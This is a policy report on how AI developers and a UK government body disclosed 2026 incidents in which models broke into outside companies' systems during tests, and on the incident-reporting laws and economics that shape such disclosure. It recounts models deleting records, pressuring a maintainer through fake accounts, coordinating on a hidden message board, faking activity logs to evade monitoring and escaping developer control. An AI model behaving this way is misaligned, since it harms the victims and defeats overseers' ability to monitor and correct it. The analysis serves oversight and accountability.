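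Anthropic corrected this account in a later assessment. Its first search had missed some test runs with internet access, and these contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic also stated that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had not mentioned any deletions in its July account.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' reasoning described the real internet as part of the simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

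Anthropic said its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. This is plausible, since it published within a week, but the early explanation was also more flattering to Anthropic than the later one. The mistakes are still a poor reason to delay disclosure. The affected organisations needed to know about the intrusions whatever the cause, and Anthropic had labelled the July account as its current understanding.

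Anthropic took longer to disclose the fourth incident than the six days it had taken in July. It found the missed records in August while gathering material for METR, which had also examined the Hugging Face attack. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic described new safeguards and mentioned the three break-ins it had already made public, but not the fourth. It may not have finished checking the records by then.

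Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It also agreed to let METR look at records from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI had not asked METR to do in its review of the Hugging Face attack.

### Meta and the leak

On 5 August The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the break-in and said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. In its statement, quoted by Shepparton News, Meta compared the incident to "previously reported instances with other companies".

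If Irregular told Meta in the last days of July, Meta had known for little more than a week when the incident leaked. Anthropic took about that long to disclose its own, but the leak makes it impossible to tell whether Meta was about to announce the incident or had decided not to.

Meta had a commercial reason to want the news kept quiet. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that Meta launched its first coding agent, Muse Code, that same Wednesday. Meta was asking companies to trust this product to work unsupervised, and an analyst told Osmonbekov that buyers were giving security more weight after the break-ins. There is no evidence that Meta held back the news for the launch.

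Two days later, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta questions to answer by 7 September. She asked for a time-stamped account covering when Meta detected the break-in, when it told the affected organisation and whether it had told any federal agency (Blunt Rochester, 2026). Meta had promised a full retrospective once it had the facts, but its first statement included none of these dates.

### Google's decision not to announce

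Google's model, Gemini, broke into three companies in May. It got into one by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in public code repositories. Google confirmed this about seven weeks after hearing from Irregular, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

GM, Equifax and OpenAI all said they needed more time to investigate or prepare. Google instead argued that it did not need to tell the public. It said the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it detected its mistake, and it compared the episode to a bug bounty, according to *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its tests.

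This position is somewhat persuasive. The companies that most urgently needed the information received it, although Google has not said when. Anthropic had publicly described the fault by early August, so another announcement would have done little to protect anyone from it. Security researchers often report a flaw privately to a system's owner and let the owner decide whether to publicise it.

But the bug-bounty comparison is weak, because a bounty programme invites researchers to look for flaws and these three companies had not invited anyone. Google's case still differs from Uber's, where the bounty label helped to hide a theft from a regulator.

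The fact that Gemini stopped is not very reassuring either. Anthropic's unreleased model also stopped by itself, but when researchers re-ran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most of the runs. Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, which is better evidence, but outsiders cannot re-run those incidents to check. Google has not named the version of Gemini involved, as TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) pointed out, so customers cannot tell whether they are using it.

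Google's silence also left policymakers with an incomplete count of the developers involved. When Blunt Rochester called for federal rules on 7 August, she cited break-ins by models from three developers. Google had known for at least a week that it was a fourth. Irregular also knew, and published its own account of the incidents on 14 August, but Google's involvement did not become public until September. A testing firm that depends on a few large developers for its work has an obvious reason to let each of them decide when to disclose an incident.

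On the public evidence, Google chose not to disclose the break-ins, but this was not concealment. No regulator appears to have asked Google about such incidents before September, and Google is not known to have made any statement that the break-ins contradicted. The next section covers whether any law required Google to report them.

### What three cases can show

OpenAI's disclosure put pressure on its rivals, who also learned from it what to look for. Anthropic started its review because of the disclosure, and Irregular warned Google only after it. Without it, the break-ins might have stayed hidden for much longer, since neither of the organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. One company's disclosure can therefore help other companies detect their own incidents sooner.

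It is less clear that a rival's disclosure makes a company more willing to tell the public. Being second or third to admit a break-in should be less embarrassing than being first, and Meta made use of that in its statement. But Google could have pointed to three rivals and still said nothing. A company may also see less need to admit a break-in once others have explained the problem.

Anthropic's timetable shows that a developer could investigate such incidents, contact the victims and publish a useful account within a week. Its incidents were at least as complicated as Google's, so Google was probably slower because it was less willing to disclose.

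The reason for that difference is much harder to identify. Anthropic found its incidents itself, and they were more serious than Google's as Google described them. The malicious package had also been on a public website, where outsiders could have traced it. Meta faced a leak during a product launch. Google disclosed last. It faced no known leak until the Journal's questions, and it could believe that its model had behaved fairly well. Any of these facts, or a difference in company culture, might explain the order in which the companies disclosed their incidents.

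These three companies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations. That would require developers that were alike in most respects but differed in one, such as whether a reporter had called. The sample also leaves out any developer that had a similar incident and kept it secret.

### A public body's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no model to sell. In July it tested Claude Mythos 5 in its own environment, without Irregular, and with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. Unlike Irregular, it gave the model internet access on purpose, to make the test resemble a real attack.

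The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute publicly reported the incident on 4 August, within five weeks of the test, and said no harm had resulted. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also been involved in an incident during the institute's tests.

In October the institute and Anthropic each published an investigation. The institute's paper, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that when researchers replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often if told its target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic's paper, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

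The institute had some reason to keep quiet, because it had chosen to leave the connection open and the safeguards off. But disclosure lost it no sales, and as a government body it has to answer to ministers and parliament. Its disclosure is consistent with the idea that commercial interests slow such admissions, but it also came two weeks after OpenAI's and five days after Anthropic's, when admitting an attack had become easier. The software's maintainer had also seen the attack and could have made it public.

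Outsiders can compare two organisations' investigations of that test, but for Gemini's three break-ins they have only brief statements from Google and Irregular, both of which had a stake in how serious the incidents appeared.

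## What the law requires AI developers to report

No US law clearly required Google to announce Gemini's break-ins. In 2025, California passed the country's first law on reporting dangerous AI incidents, but state officials concluded that it did not cover even the much larger attack on Hugging Face.

### Who must report under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or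 serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the developer was using the model internally, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Later additions are optional. If a developer's model breaks into someone else's system, SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the system's owner. Even if the law had covered the intrusion into Australia's Medicare site, OpenAI could have complied by telling only California.

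The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and relevant state agencies, and from January 2027 it must produce an annual summary without names. The legislature reasoned that details of an incident could threaten public safety or hamper the response. That makes sense until a weakness is fixed, but the exemption has no end date.

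Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine equals about 18 hours' revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

Lawmakers weakened the bill to answer its opponents. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which was the change that mattered most in 2026.

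### Why the attack on Hugging Face did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The table compares the known facts with the four kinds of critical safety incident. A model's "weights" are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what the model does. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a single incident of certain types, including an unsupervised cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

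| Kind of incident | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | Agents entered servers and copied private code | Any known theft of such weights; any injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about | An unsupervised cyberattack by agents that had evaded their developer's control | Harm on the required scale |
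| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Any injury |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguably, the increase in catastrophic risk |

Deception is the closest fit. About 1,200 agents found the hidden message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the agents falsified records that OpenAI might have used to check on them. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

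The state's conclusion therefore depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not explain how to judge that. Stealing code from one company is far less serious than killing 50 people, but hundreds of agents escaping their developer's control and hiding what they did could plausibly be the start of a much worse attack. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

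A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but this incident was not routine.

In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, criticises the catastrophic-risk test as "a judgment a developer cannot make with confidence". An unsure developer has an incentive to decide that no report is due, and the state would need the developer's own records to challenge that decision. The institute also points out that public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

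A developer with nothing to report can still violate SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They also must not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation carries the same maximum fine as a missed report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, and these provisions may give him stronger grounds for a case than the reporting duty does.

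Large developers also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could reveal a problem before it becomes an incident. But SB 53 requires summaries only of the assessments a developer has made, so, as the institute notes, a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

### Proposals to change the definition

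Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should not have vetoed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face because it would have given the state several ways to act. No court or agency ever interpreted SB 1047, so his claim is hard to test, and he was running for Congress when he made it. An auditor might have noticed OpenAI's weak monitoring before July, but an annual audit could also have come too late.

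OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

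OpenAI's proposal would require developers to report incidents even if they had not caused death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, which is a real improvement. But it would have added little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI worked out its role on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public. The proposal would have made more difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had documented that intrusion by 12 August, so OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to the Australian agency.

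The Institute for Law & AI proposes that developers be required to report earlier, whenever a model circumvents their controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. In about late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, so under this rule a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, so OpenAI could have argued that the people responsible for reporting had not yet "discovered" anything. The institute would also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

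It would also let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, and send confidential alerts to other developers exposed to the same weakness. Such alerts would have been useful in July, when several developers were using the same testing firm with the same open internet connection.

California appears not to have changed the definition so far. The legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's request. Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which told state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. In late October, lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and were still calling for further safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

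### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and later signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

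Official descriptions differ on what starts the 72-hour reporting period. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* refers to any time a developer reasonably believes one has occurred.

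A reporting deadline that runs from a developer's determination could start weeks later than one that runs from its reasonable belief. The developer could postpone the determination, as GM did with its ignition switch. Under a reasonable-belief test, the state could argue that the developer already had enough evidence.

Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and will pay the fees that fund the office. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a company hacked by an AI agent cannot sue over a late report, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

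Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A comparison of California, New York and Illinois by the accounting firm KPMG describes a critical safety incident in much the same terms as California's SB 53. If New York interprets its definition as California has, its shorter deadline would not have led to a report on Hugging Face either.

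### The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But it is unclear whether the act required OpenAI to report this attack, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

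The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental-rights laws, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the attack on Hugging Face, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

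The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidance that treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as reportable. Its examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. In the second example the model is the attacker, which supports the view that the guidance covers what OpenAI's agents did. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a developer could challenge it.

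A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds firm deadlines. A signatory must make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a serious breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July.

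Neither the act nor the code clearly covers a model that a developer uses only internally. The act applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies before a model is released. The code does not settle the question because it is a way to show compliance with the act. Constantin noted in August that the rules might not cover the model that did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI said it never intended to release that model.

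OpenAI had also used GPT-5.6 Sol in the attack, and it released that model to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the act, and that a useful report then had to cover the internal model too. This reading is sensible because the AI Office would have learned very little from a report that left out the main attacker. But it only works because, luckily, a released model took part. If the agents had all come from the internal model, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting.

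OpenAI's conduct in other cases suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry for code in the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare intrusion. It may have concluded in good faith that the act did not apply.

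### Whether the SEC's rule covers a break-in by an AI agent

The SEC's four-business-day rule (Item 1.05) applies only to public companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press, and all its known break-ins happened before then. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were already public. OpenAI, the developer with the most known incidents, is still private and has no duty to file under the rule.

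Even a listed developer usually doesn't have to file a report when the harm is to someone else. The incident must happen on or through the company's own information systems, and an agent that attacks from the developer's servers appears to meet that condition. But the incident must also jeopardise the company's own systems or the information in them. When Claude stole data from an outside company, the theft endangered that company's systems. That company might have to file if it were listed, but Anthropic would not.

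The attack on Hugging Face shows how arbitrary the result can be. According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored inside OpenAI, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If OpenAI had been publicly traded, that part of the incident would probably have met the definition. The break-in at Hugging Face might have met it too if OpenAI kept its own data there, because the rule covers systems a company uses but does not own.

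The incident would still have to be material. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could conclude that a break-in affecting a few small companies does not matter to its investors. That conclusion is harder to defend if the incident halts training or delays a major release, as happened at OpenAI, or if customers choose the company mainly for its reputation for safety.

The SEC's older rules against misleading investors may constrain Anthropic more than Item 1.05 does. If a listed developer warns that its models "could" cause a security incident when it knows that one of them already has, it risks misleading investors as Yahoo did. The SEC would only have to show that the statement was materially misleading, not that the incident met the definition of a cybersecurity incident.

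### What employees may disclose

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish some employees, called "covered employees", for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such a report.

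The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee each month on the investigation. They must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, which would make it harder for a chief executive to claim ignorance of a warning.

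Few people qualify for the whistleblower protections in California's AI law. A covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a problem during other work may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors from coverage. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and hiding an incident may not be illegal if no law requires the developer to report it.

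SB 53 allows employees to report to people with authority over them, as two OpenAI employees did when they warned executives about poor monitoring. It would protect them only if they also had reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring posed a catastrophic danger or broke the law, and an employer could dispute both. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside assessor. SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include outside assessors or journalists, so a safety researcher who warns METR of a danger has less protection than one who warns the attorney general.

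### Outside assessors and auditors

Independent experts inside a company could reveal facts that its managers would prefer to keep private, but that depends on what the experts are allowed to examine and publish. In the Hugging Face review, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. Mission Local reported that they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than Fortune reported but still excludes late May.

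Developers have since given assessors more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

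An early METR report on Anthropic shows the value and limits of this access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusion, and separately said that one of Anthropic's risk reports had understated the acceleration. So a developer that can redact evidence can't necessarily suppress an unwelcome finding, but outside readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

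These agreements still leave developers some choice, since each one decided whom to admit and on what terms. A reporting duty would apply even to a developer that preferred to admit nobody.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline carries out a voluntary accord that they signed with the White House in September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the federal approach as favouring self-regulation over government oversight. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there are agreed standards to check those controls against.

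California has also revived a form of outside checking. WilmerHale notes that two bills passed in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised framework for AI audits and independent verification organisations.

### Federal bills

A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to Merken and Scarcella. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". If it worked as described, companies would have to report such behaviour before anyone was hurt, and OpenAI might have had something to report in late May.

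Senators are also considering a duty of care that would require developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In one version, the commerce secretary could ask them for evidence. The duty would not require developers to report incidents, but they could face legal trouble if they gave misleading answers. Uber's and Cruise's worst legal trouble came from misleading federal investigators rather than from the original breach or crash.

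A federal law could also weaken reporting if it overrode state laws without imposing a reporting duty of its own. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so developers would have fewer obligations than they have now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government's active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 has a better way to avoid duplicate reporting, which is to let California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

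### The reporting duties compared

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developer determines, or reasonably believes, that a critical safety incident has occurred (official descriptions differ) | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
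| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident; under the code, developer learns of its model's involvement | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| SEC, Item 1.05 | Public company decides that a cyber incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Varies by case |

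## When hiding bad news pays: the economics and the evidence

California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Whether the fine persuades a developer to report depends on how much the developer would lose by reporting and how likely outsiders are to discover the incident anyway.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that disclosing a failure costs a company an amount D in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. If the company hides the failure and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays D anyway, plus a penalty S for having hidden it. S includes fines, extra damages and lost trust. If the chance of discovery is p, hiding costs p × (D + S) on average, so disclosure is cheaper only if

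S/D > (1 − p)/p

If the chance of being caught (p) is 0.3, the extra loss for hiding (S) must be more than about 2.3 times the loss from disclosing (D) to give a company a financial reason to disclose. A company that would lose $100 million by disclosing would therefore have to expect to lose more than another $233 million if caught hiding the problem. When p is 0.8, S need only exceed a quarter of D, or $25 million. For a regulator, raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 therefore has the same effect as increasing the penalty about ninefold.

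GM's eventual costs from the ignition switch were roughly a thousand times what improving the key would have cost, so silence would have paid only if the chance of discovery was below about 0.1%. Even if bad publicity had made an early recall ten times as expensive, the chance would have had to be below about 1%. But this calculation applies only after a company has recognised a failure, and GM had not done so in 2005.

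A company can also gain from waiting, even if it expects the facts to come out. It may want to launch a product or raise money first, or to pick a day when reporters are busy. Jens Foerderer and Sebastian Schuetz found that companies time their announcements of data breaches to coincide with other major news. They estimated that this cuts the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million, according to INFORMS's *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022). Stanford GSB's *Peter DeMarzo* (2012) describes executives similarly holding back other bad news until there is plenty of bad economic news to hide it among.

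The table shows how large S must be to make disclosure the cheaper choice when D is $100 million.

| Situation | If p is 0.3 | If p is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting has no value | $233 million | $25 million |
| Hiding brings a gain of $20 million | $300 million | $50 million |
| Discovery would come three years later, and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year | $344 million | $66 million |
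| Half of all discoveries would come after the manager has left | $567 million | $150 million |

The last row assumes that the manager who decides cares about the company's costs only while working there. If the company faces an 80% chance of discovery, this manager faces only 40%, and the penalty has to be six times larger to change the decision.

A manager's pay can have a similar effect. In a model by Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2011), managers with a long-term stake in the company disclose both extremely good and extremely bad news, while short-sighted managers are more likely to withhold bad news, particularly in good economic times. *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* suggests that managers are also more likely to withhold bad news when they can sell their shares soon after receiving them.

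But managers who leave aren't always safe. A new chief executive has little reason to protect the people who hid a failure, and prosecutors charged Joseph Sullivan after Uber had fired him.

### Why silence does not give companies away

Economists at first expected companies to disclose bad news even without a penalty for hiding it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose investors know that every company in an industry has had a data breach, and that the damage is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100 million. If all the companies stay silent, investors assume an average loss of $50 million and value each company accordingly. Companies with smaller losses then have a reason to disclose them. Once they do, investors assume that the companies still silent have lost $75 million on average, so more of those companies disclose. This continues until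 the only silent company is the one with the worst news, which has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

This argument fails if investors do not know whether a company has any news to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some companies will then hide bad news, because investors cannot tell them apart from companies with no news.

Suppose now that only one company in ten has had a breach, with the same range of damage. Investors mark down a silent company by only about $5 million, since it probably has nothing to hide. The 95% of breached companies that lost more than $5 million therefore do better by saying nothing. If half of all companies have had a breach, those with losses above $27 million stay silent. If nine in ten have had one, the threshold rises to $63 million. These figures assume that hidden news never comes out and that nobody punishes companies for hiding it.

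Suspicion can therefore make a company disclose even if outsiders have no evidence against it. An outside review could create that suspicion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible contract under which an AI developer could block publication of the reviewers' findings but would still have to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Outsiders would then know that findings existed, and a developer with good results would have a reason to publish them. A developer that allowed no review would avoid this pressure, unless customers came to expect one.

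### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

A regulator can also make disclosure cheaper by lowering the fine for someone who reports their own violation. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed why a regulator might do this.

Suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of discovering a violation and fines the company $10 million if it does. A company that keeps quiet will pay $3 million on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $3 million to anyone who comes forward, reporting is cheaper than keeping quiet, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much on average as before. The regulator saves the effort of finding those who report. A company that dislikes risk also benefits, because it pays a known sum instead of risking a $10 million fine.

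The discount works less well when most of the cost of disclosure comes from customers or lawsuits, which the regulator doesn't control. If disclosure also costs the company $5 million in lost business, hiding costs an average of $4.5 million (30% of $15 million), so the company does better by hiding even if the regulator waives the whole fine for reporting. If the regulator instead raises the fine for hiding to $20 million, hiding costs $7.5 million on average, and the company does better by reporting as long as the fine for reporting is less than $2.5 million.

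US aviation has offered a similar bargain since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots.

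Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others tell NASA about unsafe situations, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the person who reported it. But it does not fine that person or suspend their licence if they filed the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

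This immunity covers only inadvertent violations. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of qualifications, and anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years cannot use it. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The immunity also does not protect against private lawsuits.

An AI version of the scheme would be harder to keep confidential. Many thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so a report without a name reveals little about who sent it. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a description of hundreds of agents sharing a hidden message board would probably identify the developer. A break-in at another company is also closer to an accident than to a near miss, so a scheme with the FAA's exclusions might not cover it. Such a scheme would better suit earlier warnings, such as the unauthorised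 internet access that OpenAI staff saw in May 2026.

Recent proposals would borrow parts of this approach. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours to encourage early disclosure of AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that government make it easy to report AI incidents anonymously to a shared database. It also warns that fear of liability leads companies and their insurers to rely on lawyers instead of safety engineers, and to bury investigation findings that could be evidence of negligence. A larger penalty for the original failure can therefore discourage a company from investigating it properly, even if a larger penalty for hiding it would encourage disclosure.

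### What studies of withheld bad news found

The most direct evidence concerns cyber-attacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 US public companies between 2010 and 2015. It counts an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then discovered it.

| Group | Attacks | Average share-price change over about a month, relative to the market |
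|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then discovered | 47 | −3.56% |
| Described by the company as immaterial | 86 | +0.95% |

The fall was statistically significant when an outsider discovered the attack, but not when the company disclosed it. The withheld attacks also scored somewhat higher on a severity index (4.92 out of 10 against 4.32), though that difference is statistically weak. Amir and colleagues concluded that companies disclose milder attacks and hide worse ones, as Dye's theory predicts.

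Using that theory, they estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. They assumed that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company would disclose, so the largest is twice the average, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% loss from a withheld attack gives about 40%. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption and on the hidden attacks that outsiders happened to find.

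On the same figures, if disclosure costs 0.72% of a company's value and discovery costs 3.56%, hiding pays when the chance of discovery is below roughly 20%. The true break-even point was probably higher, because the withheld attacks were more serious and would have cost more than 0.72% even if the companies had disclosed them, so hiding may have been profitable even when discovery was fairly likely.

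Companies that withheld news of attacks had about 10 financial analysts following them on average, compared with 14 for those that disclosed. They had also reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. This fits the idea that companies hide more when fewer outsiders are watching, although the two groups also differed in size.

Managers who withhold news of an attack can also profit personally by trading on it. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade on an attack before disclosing it where state law clearly required them to report it. A clear duty to report may therefore limit this private gain from delay.

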